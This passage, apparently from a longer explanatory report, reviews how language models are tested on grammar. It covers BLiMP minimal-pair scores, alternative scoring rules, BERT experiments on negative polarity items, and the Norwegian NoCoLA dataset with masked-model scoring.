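| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust / *disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
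| All | 67 | | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

Transformer-XL scored 69.6%, about the same as the LSTM. The 5-gram model was trained on far more text than either but scored lower, so statistics on which words tend to occur side by side are not enough for most of BLiMP.

GPT-2 came within about two points of people, or beat them, on all three kinds of agreement. But like the models Linzen and colleagues tested, it did worse with attractors, scoring 22 points lower on pairs like "The sisters who met Cheryl bake / bakes" than on pairs without one. Islands were the hardest category overall, with the LSTM and Transformer-XL both below 50%. Negative polarity items were nearly as hard for the LSTM, and quantifiers were GPT-2's second-worst category.

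Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues retrained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on smaller samples to see how scores depend on the amount of text. Each doubling of the text added about 6 points to the LSTM's score on anaphor agreement, but less than half a point to either model's score on islands. They estimated that, at this rate, the two models would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on the hardest categories. GPT-2's result makes this estimate look much too pessimistic. GPT-2 was trained on nearly 80 times as much text as Transformer-XL, which at the measured rate should add 2 or 3 points on islands, but it scored 22 points higher. The extra text may not explain the whole gain, though, because GPT-2 was also a different model trained on different text.

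### Passing one set and failing its counterpart

The filler-gap category shows how misleading a high score on one set can be. In "Nina has learned who most men sound like", the word "who" (the filler) belongs after "like", where the sentence has a gap. A question word of this kind needs a gap somewhere later, while "that" needs a clause without one. Two contrasts follow from the rule:

- Without a gap, "that" is right: "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad", and not "who many organizations have alarmed Chad".
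- With a gap, the question word is right: "Nina has learned who most men sound like", and not "that most men sound like".

BLiMP has two sets for each contrast, one of them with extra material before the point where the gap would be. A model that knows the rule should do well on all four. These are the percentages of correct pairs, with the average worked out from them:

| | No gap | No gap, longer | Gap | Gap, longer | Average |
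|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 83 | 81 | 18 | 20 | 51 |
| LSTM | 97 | 97 | 43 | 14 | 63 |
| Transformer-XL | 86 | 91 | 42 | 17 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 97 | 94 | 56 | 56 | 76 |
| People | 97 | 92 | 77 | 75 | 85 |

The LSTM matched or beat people on both sets without a gap, but those scores alone don't show that it mastered the construction. A program that always preferred "that" to a question word would get 100% on those two sets and 0% on the others, and the LSTM's results look much like this. The 5-gram model's average is almost exactly what such a program would get. GPT-2 does better, so it is probably somewhat sensitive to gaps, but a general preference for "that" could account for much of its success on the two sets without a gap.

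Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues conclude that researchers need several sets of minimal pairs to say anything about a model's knowledge of a rule. They doubt that GPT-2 could do so well on agreement without some general notion of singular and plural, but they would want further evidence, such as tests with invented nouns, to rule that possibility out.

A second set of pairs isn't enough to test a model on islands. The model may give a low probability to a question that moves a word out of an island because of that movement, or because it gives islands a low probability in any sentence. The standard remedy, which BLiMP's pairs don't allow, is to compare four sentences, with and without an island and with and without the movement, and check whether the sentence with both is less probable than their separate effects would predict.

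### The conflict over argument structure

Argument structure concerns which verbs go with which subjects and objects. For example, "disturb" can take a person as its object, but "boast" can't. Warstadt and Bowman had found that this was one of the strongest areas for BERT, GPT and an older system after training on CoLA. On BLiMP, with no such training, GPT-2 trailed people by almost 12 points in this category, and the LSTM barely beat the 5-gram model.

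Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues note that CoLA's labels cover argument structure especially well. About 15% of the sentences in Warstadt, Singh and Bowman's training sources come from Levin's 1993 reference book on verbs, which catalogues the patterns each verb allows, and two smaller sources deal with similar questions. A classifier could learn much of what BLiMP tests from these labels. The 2018 experiments fit this explanation, since the classifier trained on CoLA did better than a language model with a cut-off on sentences like "The bubble popped / blew", but worse on agreement.

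It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two tests also measure different things. Warstadt and Bowman scored classifiers on every sentence that contained a given construction, such as a passive, regardless of what made the sentence good or bad. A classifier could therefore score well under "argument structure" by detecting an error of another kind. In BLiMP's argument structure pairs, the good sentence differs from the bad one in how well the verb fits its subject or object. Having many labeled examples doesn't guarantee success either, since CoLA's training sources include Ross's dissertation on islands and the classifiers still had trouble with questions.

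BLiMP may also understate what GPT-2 knows. Many verbs have a second use that muddies the contrast, as in "The spa boasts 10 pools". And the results for individual sets are suspiciously uneven:

| Set | Example | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intransitive | Some glaciers are vaporizing / *scaring | 82 | 90 | 86 |
| Transitive | …nieces have toured / *coped that art gallery | 91 | 49 | 87 |

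GPT-2 assigns sentences like "Some glaciers are scaring" a lower probability than their grammatical counterparts in nine out of ten pairs, so it presumably encodes something about which verbs need objects. Oddly, it scores at about chance on the reverse contrast, where a far simpler model gets 91%. GPT-2 may assign higher probability to many of the intransitive verbs in the vocabulary for reasons unrelated to grammar. That would raise its score on the first set and lower it on the second, much as a preference for "that" does with gaps. Nobody has shown that this is the cause. Whatever the cause, the transitive set alone lowers GPT-2's average for the category by almost 4 points.

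The labels are still the most likely reason for most of the conflict. Settling this would require scoring one model on the same sentences before and after training it on labels.

### Four ways to score a pair

All the BLiMP figures so far compare whole sentences. Researchers also use three other rules:

| Rule | Example | What the rule compares |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | The cat eats mice / *The cat eat mice | The summed log probabilities of all tokens in each sentence |
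| One prefix | The cat eats mice / *The cat eat mice | "eats" and "eat", both after "The cat" |
| Two prefixes | The cat eats mice / *The cats eats mice | "eats" after "The cat" and "eats" after "The cats" |
| Average per token | Any pair | The sum for each sentence, divided by its number of tokens |

Linzen and colleagues used the one-prefix rule. The two-prefix rule suits pairs that differ early, such as "No students have ever" and "Most students have ever". It compares only the probability of "ever" in each sentence, so the rarity of "no students" doesn't count against the grammatical sentence. Both prefix rules ignore everything after the critical word, but they require the sentence to become clearly grammatical or ungrammatical at that word, which rules out many of BLiMP's sets.

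Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues compared the first three rules on the sets that allow it. The scores were similar when averaged over many sets, and they saw no strong reason to give up whole-sentence scoring. The choice did matter for particular models and categories. Transformer-XL did much worse on binding and two kinds of agreement with whole-sentence scoring, apparently because its predictions for the last few words often outweighed a correct preference at the critical word. GPT-2, however, did better on binding with whole-sentence scoring. The prefix rules are therefore better for studying one construction closely, and whole-sentence scoring for a broad survey.

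Averaging per token makes sense when the two sentences differ in length, since every extra token lowers the sum. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) uses it for that reason. But when both sentences have the same number of words, averaging can favor the wrong one if a word splits into more tokens than its replacement. In the casseroles pair, the invented totals are −29.75 for the acceptable sentence and −31.65 for the other. If "disgusts" becomes two tokens and the totals stay the same, the unacceptable sentence averages −5.28 over six tokens and the acceptable one −5.95 over five. The unacceptable sentence then scores higher because the extra token is easy to predict and raises its average.

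Ide and colleagues found that averaging per token lowered the BLiMP scores of three large models by 2 to 3 points. On a Chinese collection built in the same way, three models lost between 9 and 11 points. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a comparison of 30 models usually known as HELM, also averages per token, so its BLiMP scores are not directly comparable with those of Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues.

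### What recent models score

HELM's models all scored about the same on BLiMP. One surprise was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that did very well on most other tasks but was among the worst on irregular forms and quantifiers. The paper suggests that instruction tuning, further training to follow users' requests, may be responsible. Ide and colleagues' results point the same way. They scored whole sentences with three models from 2023 and 2024, and with the instruction-tuned version of each:

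| Model | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 79.6 | 77.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2-57B | 80.4 | 79.7 |

The changes are small, but all three are drops. Tuning alters the probabilities that the method relies on, so even a test without labels can misrepresent what a model learned in pretraining if it has since been trained further.

The first column is more surprising, because Llama-3-70B scores two points lower than the GPT-2 model tested in 2020 despite having about 90 times as many parameters. Ide and colleagues compressed the models to four bits per weight, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat. But compression is probably not the main reason for the low score, since *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) also reports about 80% on English minimal pairs.

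Models may well have learned more grammar since GPT-2. When Tang and Qu asked three much newer models to pick the better sentence, their majority vote matched BLiMP's label on 98.3% of the 348 pairs. This test differs from comparing probabilities, and the models may have trained on BLiMP, which has been public for years. Still, the gap between the results is large enough to suggest that whole-sentence probability doesn't capture much of what recent models can do with these pairs.

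Scores in other languages vary with the model's training as much as with its size. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Romanian and adds constructions that English lacks, such as the marker "pe" before some objects. Native speakers chose the intended sentence 96% of the time on the main, hand-written part. A Romanian version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters scored 90%, and RoBERT, a Romanian masked model, scored 92%. Two multilingual models with 7 and 9 billion parameters each scored 82%. Popa and colleagues corrected the scores for word frequency and length, so these figures are not comparable with English ones.

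Some of the contrasts that were hard in 2020 are still hard. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items, words like "ever", in many languages and compares the results with scores on agreement. In Dutch, six models averaged 87.9% on polarity items and 96.3% on agreement. In Icelandic, the averages were 66.7% and 86.4%. The Icelandic polarity score is based on only 47 pairs, and one model got 6.4% of them right. A score so far below chance suggests that something other than grammar determined the model's choices, as with the 5-gram model and "most students".

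## One grammatical rule tested by five methods

BLiMP and CoLA gave conflicting results on argument structure, but they differ in their sentences, in their scoring, and in whether the models train on labels. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) held more of these factors constant in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*. They used five methods to test BERT on a single rule of English, which governs where words like "any" and "ever" can appear.

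### The rule

In a plain statement, negative polarity items such as "any" and "ever" need something negative nearby:

- Mary hasn't eaten any cookies.
- *Mary has eaten any cookies.
- *Any cookies haven't been eaten.

Linguists call the word that makes a polarity item possible, here "n't", its licensor. The third sentence has a licensor, but "any" is outside the licensor's scope, the part of the sentence it affects. A sentence with a polarity item is acceptable only if the item is within the scope of a licensor.

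Besides negation, questions, if-clauses, "only" and superlatives also allow "any" and "ever". A popular theory is that these environments all support inferences from the general to the specific. For example, "I haven't been to France" implies "I haven't been to Paris", but "I have been to France" doesn't imply "I have been to Paris". The theory doesn't easily explain questions and "only", and linguists have not agreed on a replacement. So it isn't obvious that a model that has learned the rule for eight environments should be able to apply it to a ninth.

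Polarity items also vary. DeCarlo, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *NPIs Aren't Exactly Easy*, compared eight of them in nine contexts. "Exactly", as in "None of the students have exactly been getting good grades", works only with negation, while "any" and "ever" work in all nine. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues used only "any" and "ever", so the rule they tested was simpler than the rule for English as a whole.

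### Eight sentences at a time

They generated 136,000 sentences from templates. The nine environments are adverbs such as "rarely", conditionals, "no" before a noun, "not", "only", quantifiers such as "every", embedded questions, simple questions and superlatives. Most of the sentences come in sets of eight, which combine three features in every possible way:

| Licensor | Polarity item | In scope | Sentence |
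|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery. |
| yes | yes | no | *Those boys ever wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. |
| yes | no | yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors often went to an art gallery. |
| yes | no | no | Those boys often wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. |
| no | yes | yes | *Those boys say that the doctors ever went to an art gallery. |
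| no | yes | no | *Those boys ever say that the doctors went to an art gallery. |
| no | no | yes | Those boys say that the doctors often went to an art gallery. |
| no | no | no | Those boys often say that the doctors went to an art gallery. |

When a word is missing, a similar one replaces it, and "in scope" then refers to the replacement's position. Three of the five minimal pairs in each set differ in the polarity item, one in the licensor and one in scope. Sets for simple questions have only four sentences and two pairs, because every position in a question such as "Has the guy worked with any teenagers?" is in scope.

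The three pairs that differ in the polarity item are a weak test because the sentence with "ever" is always the unacceptable one. A program that rejects every sentence containing "any" or "ever" gets all three right without using any information about licensors. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues included a baseline that ignores word order and combines a fixed list of numbers for each word, and it scored almost perfectly on these pairs.

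Native speakers rated 500 of the sentences, with 20 people rating each one, and agreed with the labels 82.8% of the time. Agreement was lower for "any" (78.3%) than for "ever" (87.3%), probably because "any" has a second use that needs no licensor, as in "Pick a card, any card". The labels are least reliable for quantifiers, where a majority of raters accepted only 55% of the sentences labeled good, such as "Every actress who was talking about any high schools criticizes the children".

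### The five methods

| Method | What learns from labelled sentences | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no classification | BERT and a classifier on top of it | The verdict on a single sentence matches its label |
| Absolute pairs | The same | The verdicts on both sentences of a pair are right |
| Ranked pairs | The same | The acceptable sentence gets the higher rating |
| Filling a blank | Nothing | BERT gives the word from the acceptable sentence a higher probability |
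| Probing | A small classifier on top of a frozen BERT | The classifier detects a licensor, a polarity item, or whether the item is in scope |

The paper calls the ranked pairs "gradient" and the blank-filling test a "cloze test". For the three methods with a fine-tuned classifier, the researchers also varied the source of the training sentences, using CoLA, the tested environment, one other environment, the other eight, or all nine. Each environment supplied 10,000 training sentences.

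They also tried two versions of BERT with extra training, one on whether one sentence follows from another and one on sentence structure. Neither did better overall than plain BERT on acceptability.

### Training on the environment or holding it out

After training on any one of the nine environments, BERT classified new sentences from it perfectly, with an MCC of 1.0. People disagreed with about one label in six, so the classifier must be matching the templates' labels even where speakers disagree with them. The same is true of a model with a near-perfect score on BLiMP.

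A separate set of 104 handwritten sentences supports this reading. BERT did better on them after training on CoLA than after training on the generated sentences, although training on CoLA gave worse results for most of the nine environments. Unlike the templates, the handwritten set includes sentences in which the polarity item comes after the licensor but outside its scope. An example would be "The man who did not call has ever been late". In the table above, the misplaced "ever" comes before "whether", so a classifier could judge these sentences correctly using only the rule that the licensor must come first.

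Holding out an environment is a harder test. When BERT trained on the other eight environments, its MCC stayed above 0.9 on conditionals and on sentences with "not", but fell to 0.58 on simple questions. These numbers are easier to judge next to what two crude rules would earn on complete sets of sentences:

| Rule | MCC on sets of eight | MCC on simple questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every sentence with "any" or "ever" | 0.77 | 0.58 |
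| Reject them only if the sentence has no licensor anywhere | 0.75 | 1.00 |

An MCC above 0.9 is higher than either rule could produce, so for conditionals and "not" the classifier must have used both the licensor and its position. But the score on simple questions is what a classifier would get by always rejecting "any" and "ever". Other mistakes could produce the same score, but this one fits the finding that BERT had almost no trouble with pairs that differ in the polarity item.

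One plausible reason questions are the exception is that a simple question has no licensing word like "not", as Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) point out in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*. Licensing depends instead on the structure of the whole sentence, as in "Has the guy" against "The guy has". They tested LSTMs on the same nine environments without labels, by checking whether "any" or "ever" was more probable in the licensing context than in its counterpart. Simple questions again scored lowest, at 72%, and "no" before a noun scored highest, at 93%.

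Holding out labels doesn't mean that BERT had never met the construction. Its pretraining text surely contained many questions with "any". Jumelet and colleagues ran the stricter experiment. They trained new LSTMs on text from which they had deleted the sentences with polarity items in one environment, and then tested that environment:

| Environment | Full text | Sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|
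| Conditionals | 80% | 65% |
| "Not" | 82% | 69% |
| "Only" | 84% | 74% |
| Simple questions | 72% | 68% |
| Embedded questions | 85% | 83% |

The LSTMs' accuracy stayed above the 50% expected from guessing, so they did apply something they had learned from the other environments. Accuracy dropped most on conditionals and "not", the two environments where BERT did so well without labels for them. The comparison is loose because BERT is a different kind of model, but it suggests that BERT's success on held-out conditionals depended a good deal on conditionals it had seen in pretraining, and that the labels from the other environments mainly helped it learn what the task was.

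Researchers disagree about whether a model has one rule for all environments. Jumelet and colleagues argue that their LSTMs use a general notion of which contexts support inferences from the general to the specific. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found no such common mechanism in Transformers. They copied internal values from a model's run on one sentence into its run on another and measured how much this changed the next prediction. For sentences with fillers and gaps, the same few components mattered in every construction. For polarity items, the important components differed between environments such as conditionals and superlatives. If BERT works in a similar way, there is little reason to expect training on eight environments to help equally no matter which environment is the ninth.

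### Ranking the pair or judging both sentences

In an invented example, the classifier rates the acceptable sentence of a pair 0.40 and the unacceptable one 0.10, and it calls a sentence acceptable above 0.50. It ranks the pair correctly but rejects both sentences, so the pair counts as correct under ranked scoring and wrong under absolute scoring. The reverse can't happen, because a classifier that accepts the good sentence and rejects the bad one has also ranked them correctly. Random guessing gets 50% of pairs right under ranked scoring and 25% under absolute scoring, which requires two correct guesses per pair.

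BERT ranked the sentences in each pair almost perfectly for all three kinds of pair and in nearly all environments. Under absolute scoring, it did almost as well on pairs that differ in the polarity item, but worse on pairs that differ in the licensor or in scope. The baseline had trouble with licensor and scope pairs even under ranking. The two sentences of the scope pair in the example above contain the same words, so a program that ignores word order must give them the same rating.

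The near-perfect ranked score comes from a classifier trained on labelled data, so it isn't evidence for testing models without training, even though the test uses minimal pairs. The absolute score comes from the same classifier, with the same weights, on the same pairs. Only the scoring differs, so the whole advantage of ranking comes from comparing two sentences.

Psychologists have the same problem with human judges, some of whom say "acceptable" more readily than others. Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, propose a standard statistical method that measures separately how well a person tells good sentences from bad and how strongly they favour one answer. Ranking a pair removes most of the effect of this bias, which absolute scoring retains. Such a bias may explain the poor result on simple questions. A classifier could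 rate "Has the guy worked with any teenagers?" above "The guy has worked with any teenagers" and still reject both.

The better score depends on the use. Ranking is enough to show whether a model distinguishes the two sentences at all. A program that flags errors in essays also needs a cut-off, so the absolute score is closer to how it would perform.

### Filling a blank without training

Only the blank-filling test is zero-shot. The researchers hid the one word that differs between the two sentences in a pair and compared the probabilities BERT gave the two candidates. In "The guests who ___ love any actors had left libraries", BERT should give the licensor "rarely" a higher probability than the ordinary adverb "sometimes". In "Those boys say that the doctors ___ went to an art gallery", "often" should get a higher probability than "ever".

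Accuracy on the presence of the polarity item ranged from 76% to 93% across the environments, and accuracy on the licensor varied much more. BERT did especially well with conditionals, "not" and "only", and badly with quantifiers and superlatives.

BERT had therefore learned a good deal about the rule before it was trained on any labels. But the test requires sentences of equal length that differ in a single token. This excludes the scope pairs, in which a word changes position, and the pair of a simple question and its matching statement. As a result, the test can't check the licensor in simple questions, where the trained classifier did worst.

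Word frequency can also affect scores. When the two sentences in a pair differ in the polarity item, the correct one always has the ordinary word, so a model can gain points just because "often" is more common than "ever" in such positions. When they differ in the licensor, frequency may favour either sentence, which could explain some of the variation. Jumelet and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same polarity item in two contexts. Their LSTMs were also fairly weak on superlatives (76%) and quantifiers (79%), so frequency is probably not the only reason for BERT's low scores on them.

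The blank-filling scores are lower than the ranking scores, but this gap doesn't measure the effect of training either, because blank-filling compares two words in a fixed context, while ranking compares ratings of two whole sentences and uses a larger set of pairs.

### Probing for the parts of the rule

The probes tested for three features rather than for acceptability itself. None of these features determines acceptability alone, so a model could accept "ever" in the wrong place even if a probe detected licensors perfectly from its representations. With plain BERT, a probe detected licensors almost perfectly, but results for scope were inconsistent. Fine-tuning BERT on the polarity sentences before probing made scope easier to detect.

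The baseline that ignores word order was also nearly perfect on licensors, which makes the good result for them less impressive. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues suggest that licensors resemble one another in the baseline's word lists because they tend to occur near polarity items, and that BERT may rely on this too. Scope, by contrast, requires information about word order. Even a strong probe result is weak evidence about behaviour, and *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that success in probing for syntax does not explain how well models do on BLiMP.

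### Whether several methods are needed

Warstadt, Cao and colleagues conclude that researchers should use several methods, because each reveals different aspects of a model's knowledge. Their results support this advice, since someone who saw only the ranked pairs would think BERT had mastered the rule, while someone who saw only the 0.58 on simple questions might think it had learned little more than to avoid two words.

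But some of the disagreements come from how the methods were set up, not from "different aspects of knowledge". Ranked and absolute scores differ because of where the classifier puts its cut-off, and the gap between 1.0 and 0.58 comes from which labels it was trained on. Adding methods helps most when they differ in one respect at a time, as the two ways of scoring pairs do. If the paper had reported only ranked pairs and yes-or-no classification of held-out environments, readers could not have told whether the pair format or the choice of sentences caused the difference.

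When a model scores close to 100% in almost every environment, the test can't show that one environment is harder than another. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues call this a ceiling effect. But absolute scoring, the blanks and the probes all found differences in difficulty between environments. A hard test, on the other hand, might miss knowledge that an easier one would reveal.

Models can now get near-perfect scores on zero-shot tests as well. On the English part of *BLiMPPI*, all 12 multilingual models scored between 98.1% and 99.1% without training on the task, while a 5-gram model scored 62.3%. The English part has 212 pairs, so the best and worst multilingual models differ by only about two pairs. The benchmark also leaves out conditionals, which proved hard to turn into minimal pairs. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 papers published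 up to July 2025, reports a lower median score, below 75%, on BLiMP's polarity items, though much of that literature concerns BERT and other early models.

One way to avoid the ceiling is to measure the size of a preference as well as its direction. In *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any*, Tang (2026) calculated how much each context raises the probability of a sentence with "any", compared with a control such as "those things", and divided this by the effect of negation. A value of 1 means the context has as large an effect as "not". Averaged over 11 open models, the values were 0.35 for "only", 0.54 for "the first to" and 0.25 for "regret".

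Almost all of the models gave "any" some advantage in these contexts, so a simple count of passes would have produced excellent results. Bad sentences are unlikely to explain the smaller effect, because three AI models rated "any" nearly as good in these contexts as under negation. Tang also asked the tested models directly which of two sentences was more natural. Most of those that could do this task clearly showed the English pattern, whereas only 3 of the 11 had met the study's criterion for it in their sentence probabilities.

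## The same Norwegian sentences scored both ways: NoCoLA

Jentoft and Samuel tried two methods on eleven models, using mistakes made by learners of Norwegian, whereas the polarity experiments tried several methods on one rule of English and one family of models. Their dataset, NoCoLA, has 144,867 labelled sentences for training and testing classifiers and 99,115 minimal pairs for scoring models without further training. Both sets come from the same essays, so unfamiliar topics or vocabulary can't explain why a model does well on one and badly on the other.

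### From exam essays to two test sets

The essays are answers to two Norwegian exams at roughly intermediate level, from around the year 2000. Native speakers corrected all 1,935 submissions and gave each correction a code for the kind of change it made. Jentoft and Samuel built the two test sets from these corrections:

1. They took the fully corrected version of each sentence as the acceptable one.
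2. For each error the learner had made, they produced a version with only that error in it.
3. For the pairs, they matched each of these faulty versions with the corrected sentence.
4. For classification, they shuffled all the sentences and divided them at random into a training set (116,195), a development set (14,289) and a test set (14,383).

A sentence with three errors therefore gives one acceptable sentence, three unacceptable ones and three pairs. In one pair, the learner wrote "med" (with) instead of "men" (but) in "Jeg er ikke nordmann, med jeg trives i Norge". Another learner wrote "Hvis du har tillatelse, du kan fiske også" (If you have a permit, you can fish too). Norwegian puts the verb second in a main clause, so "du kan" should be "kan du".

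Many of the errors, such as misspellings and missing commas or capital letters, have little to do with grammar in the linguist's sense. NoCoLA includes them in the proportion that learners made them. The error codes also describe the correction, such as "add a word", rather than the rule the learner broke. Jentoft and Samuel acknowledge that NoCoLA measures how well a model separates acceptable from unacceptable text, but not how much of Norwegian grammar it has learned.

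The random division makes the classification scores harder to interpret. Each faulty sentence in the test set has about an 80% chance of having its corrected version in the training set, labelled acceptable. A classifier could learn something from these nearly identical sentences that it hadn't learned in pretraining. Unlike CoLA, NoCoLA has no separate test on publications that the classifier never trained on.

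Jentoft and Samuel consider classification more practical, but they prefer minimal pairs for estimating a model's "innate" grammatical understanding because the pairs don't use labels. Whether the score reflects grammar depends on the errors in the pairs and on the scoring rule.

### Scoring a sentence by hiding its tokens

All eleven models are masked language models, so they can't provide an ordinary sentence probability. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, describe how to get a score from them anyway:

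1. Make as many copies of the sentence as it has tokens.
2. Hide a different token in each copy.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the log probability it gives to the hidden token.
4. Add up the results.

For a sentence S with tokens s₁ to sₙ, this gives the pseudo-log-likelihood, or PLL:

PLL(S) = log P(s₁ given the other tokens) + … + log P(sₙ given the other tokens)

Jentoft and Samuel divide the sum by n, so they compare averages per token.

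A PLL can differ greatly from a log probability, as the name "San Francisco" shows. GPT-2, which reads from left to right, assigns log probabilities of −7.749 to "San" and −0.944 to "Francisco" after "San", a total of −8.693. For the masked model RoBERTa, Salazar and colleagues report −0.006 for "San" when "Francisco" is visible and −1.000 for "Francisco" when "San" is visible, a total of −1.006. RoBERTa's total is closer to zero because each word makes the other easy to guess, even though the name is rare. A PLL measures how well the words of a sentence fit together and is much less affected by how rare the whole combination is.

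Seeing the words on both sides can help a model judge grammar. In the BLiMP pair "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill have / has resembled those photographs", GPT-2 has to predict the verb straight after a singular name, and it ranked the wrong sentence higher. BERT could also use the words after the verb, and it ranked the pair correctly. On all of BLiMP, Salazar and colleagues report 84.2% for the smaller BERT and 86.5% for the larger RoBERTa, against 82.6% for a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters. RoBERTa scored about 10 points higher than GPT-2 on islands, polarity items and sentences with fillers and gaps. They conclude that these contrasts had looked hard partly because GPT-2 reads from left to right. But RoBERTa also had four times as much training text as GPT-2, which may explain part of its gain.

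### Words that split into several tokens

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, point out that the method overrates words that are split into several tokens. BERT, for example, splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". When only one piece is hidden, the other two make it easy to guess, so the word gets a good score even where it is unexpected.

Their correction hides the later pieces of the same word along with the token being predicted. For "souvenir", the model predicts "so" without seeing "uven" or "ir", then "uven" without seeing "ir", and finally "ir" with both earlier pieces visible. They also tried hiding the whole word every time, but this penalised long words too heavily.

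Misspellings are a likely place for the fault to matter, because a tokenizer often has no single token for a misspelt word. One learner wrote "De er en rik fammilie" ("They are a rich family"), where "familie" has one m. The numbers below are invented. They assume that "familie" is one token and "fammilie" is three, and that the other four words add −6.0 to both sentences:

| | "familie" | "fammilie" |
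|---|---|---|
| Original rule: the word | −2.5 | −0.8 − 0.7 − 0.3 = −1.8 |
| Original rule: sentence, average per token | −1.70 | −1.11 |
| Corrected rule: the word | −2.5 | −6.0 − 4.0 − 0.3 = −10.3 |
| Corrected rule: sentence, average per token | −1.70 | −2.33 |

Under the original rule, the misspelt sentence scores higher because the pieces of the misspelt word are easy to predict from one another. Averaging over tokens widens the gap, because the sentence has two extra tokens that barely lower its total score. The corrected rule ranks the correctly spelt sentence first.

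On BLiMP, the correction raised the scores of four models by between 0.2 and 1.3 points. BLiMP's sentences contain no misspellings, so the effect on NoCoLA could be larger. Jentoft and Samuel used the original rule.

A PLL also depends on what was masked in the model's pretraining. In *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) pretrained two otherwise identical models on the same English text. One learned to predict single masked tokens and the other whole masked words. The second model scored 80.1% on BLiMP, against 83.4% for the first, yet did no worse after fine-tuning on other language tasks (88.4 against 88.2 on average). Samuel and colleagues attribute its lower BLiMP score to the scoring method, which masks parts of words, unlike the model's pretraining. So a masked model can score 3 points lower on minimal pairs without any sign that it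 learned less about language.

### Two rankings of eleven models

The table combines the two sets of results. The classifier scores are averages over five runs, with the MCC multiplied by 100. The descriptions of the training text come from *NorBench* (Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2023), a wider comparison of Norwegian models.

| Model | Pretraining text | Pairs correct (%) | Rank | Classifier MCC | Rank |
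|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorBERT 1 | Norwegian news and Wikipedia | 90.83 | 1 | 35.85 | 10 |
| NB-BERT large | Norwegian, National Library collection | 90.51 | 2 | 59.68 | 2 |
| NorBERT 3 base | Norwegian, many sources | 90.44 | 3 | 59.21 | 3 |
| ScandiBERT | Five Nordic languages | 90.27 | 4 | 57.12 | 6 |
| NorBERT 3 large | Norwegian, many sources | 90.01 | 5 | 60.96 | 1 |
| NB-BERT base | As mBERT, then the National Library collection | 89.04 | 6 | 58.10 | 5 |
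| NorBERT 2 | Norwegian web and library text | 88.51 | 7 | 56.09 | 7 |
| XLM-R large | 100 languages | 88.27 | 8 | 58.56 | 4 |
| XLM-R base | 100 languages | 88.02 | 9 | 55.14 | 8 |
| mBERT | Wikipedia in 104 languages | 79.53 | 10 | 46.39 | 9 |
| BERT | English only | 59.48 | 11 | 23.99 | 11 |

NorBERT 1 is the best model on the pairs but the second worst as a classifier. Its classification accuracy is 71.53%, only about 3 points above the roughly 68.5% that always answering "unacceptable" would achieve. Its MCC is well above 0, so the classifier learned something, but far less than the other Norwegian models did.

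Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 120, and NorBERT 1 contributes 81 of that total. The correlation is about 0.45 for all eleven models and about 0.82 without NorBERT 1. Jentoft and Samuel do not give a correlation; these figures were calculated for this report from their two tables.

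The correlation of 0.82 slightly overstates how closely the two methods agree. BERT and mBERT come last or nearly last in both rankings, and any reasonable test would probably put them there. Without those two and NorBERT 1, the correlation is 0.64, though the eight models left are too few to estimate it precisely.

The order of the top models in the pair ranking is also fragile. The five best models lie within 0.82 points of one another, and on BLiMP the correction for split words changed one model's score by more than that. Large gaps, such as the 11 points between NorBERT 1 and mBERT, are safer to interpret.

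### Capital letters and spelling

Jentoft and Samuel also report the pair scores for ten types of error. NB-BERT large scores between 85% and 96% on nine of them, but only 17.01% on capitalisation. Its developers trained it on uncased text, in which every letter is lower case. This result therefore reflects text processing, but it still counts towards a score meant to estimate grammatical understanding.

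Guessing would earn about 50%, and there are two possible explanations for the lower figure. The software that prepares text for the model may turn capitals into lower case. A pair like "nå liker jeg meg godt i Oslo" and "Nå liker jeg meg godt i Oslo" would then become identical and get the same score, which doesn't count as a correct answer. If the software keeps the capitals, they would be unfamiliar to the model, which would tend to give the higher score to the sentence with fewer of them, and that sentence is the wrong one whenever a learner forgot a capital.

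NB-BERT large would probably rank first without the capitalisation pairs. It trails NorBERT 1 by 0.32 points overall but by 77 points on capitalisation, so removing those pairs would put it ahead if they make up more than about 0.4% of the total. They probably do, since NB-BERT large beats NorBERT 1 on six of the other nine error types and still scores lower overall. If they made up 2%, for example, NB-BERT large would score 92.0% on the remaining pairs and NorBERT 1 would score 90.8%.

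Spelling may be hiding another effect of this kind. Jentoft and Samuel remark that larger models don't seem to do better on the pairs. The separate types of error give a more mixed picture (each cell has the base model first, then the large one):

| Model | Inflection | Word choice | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
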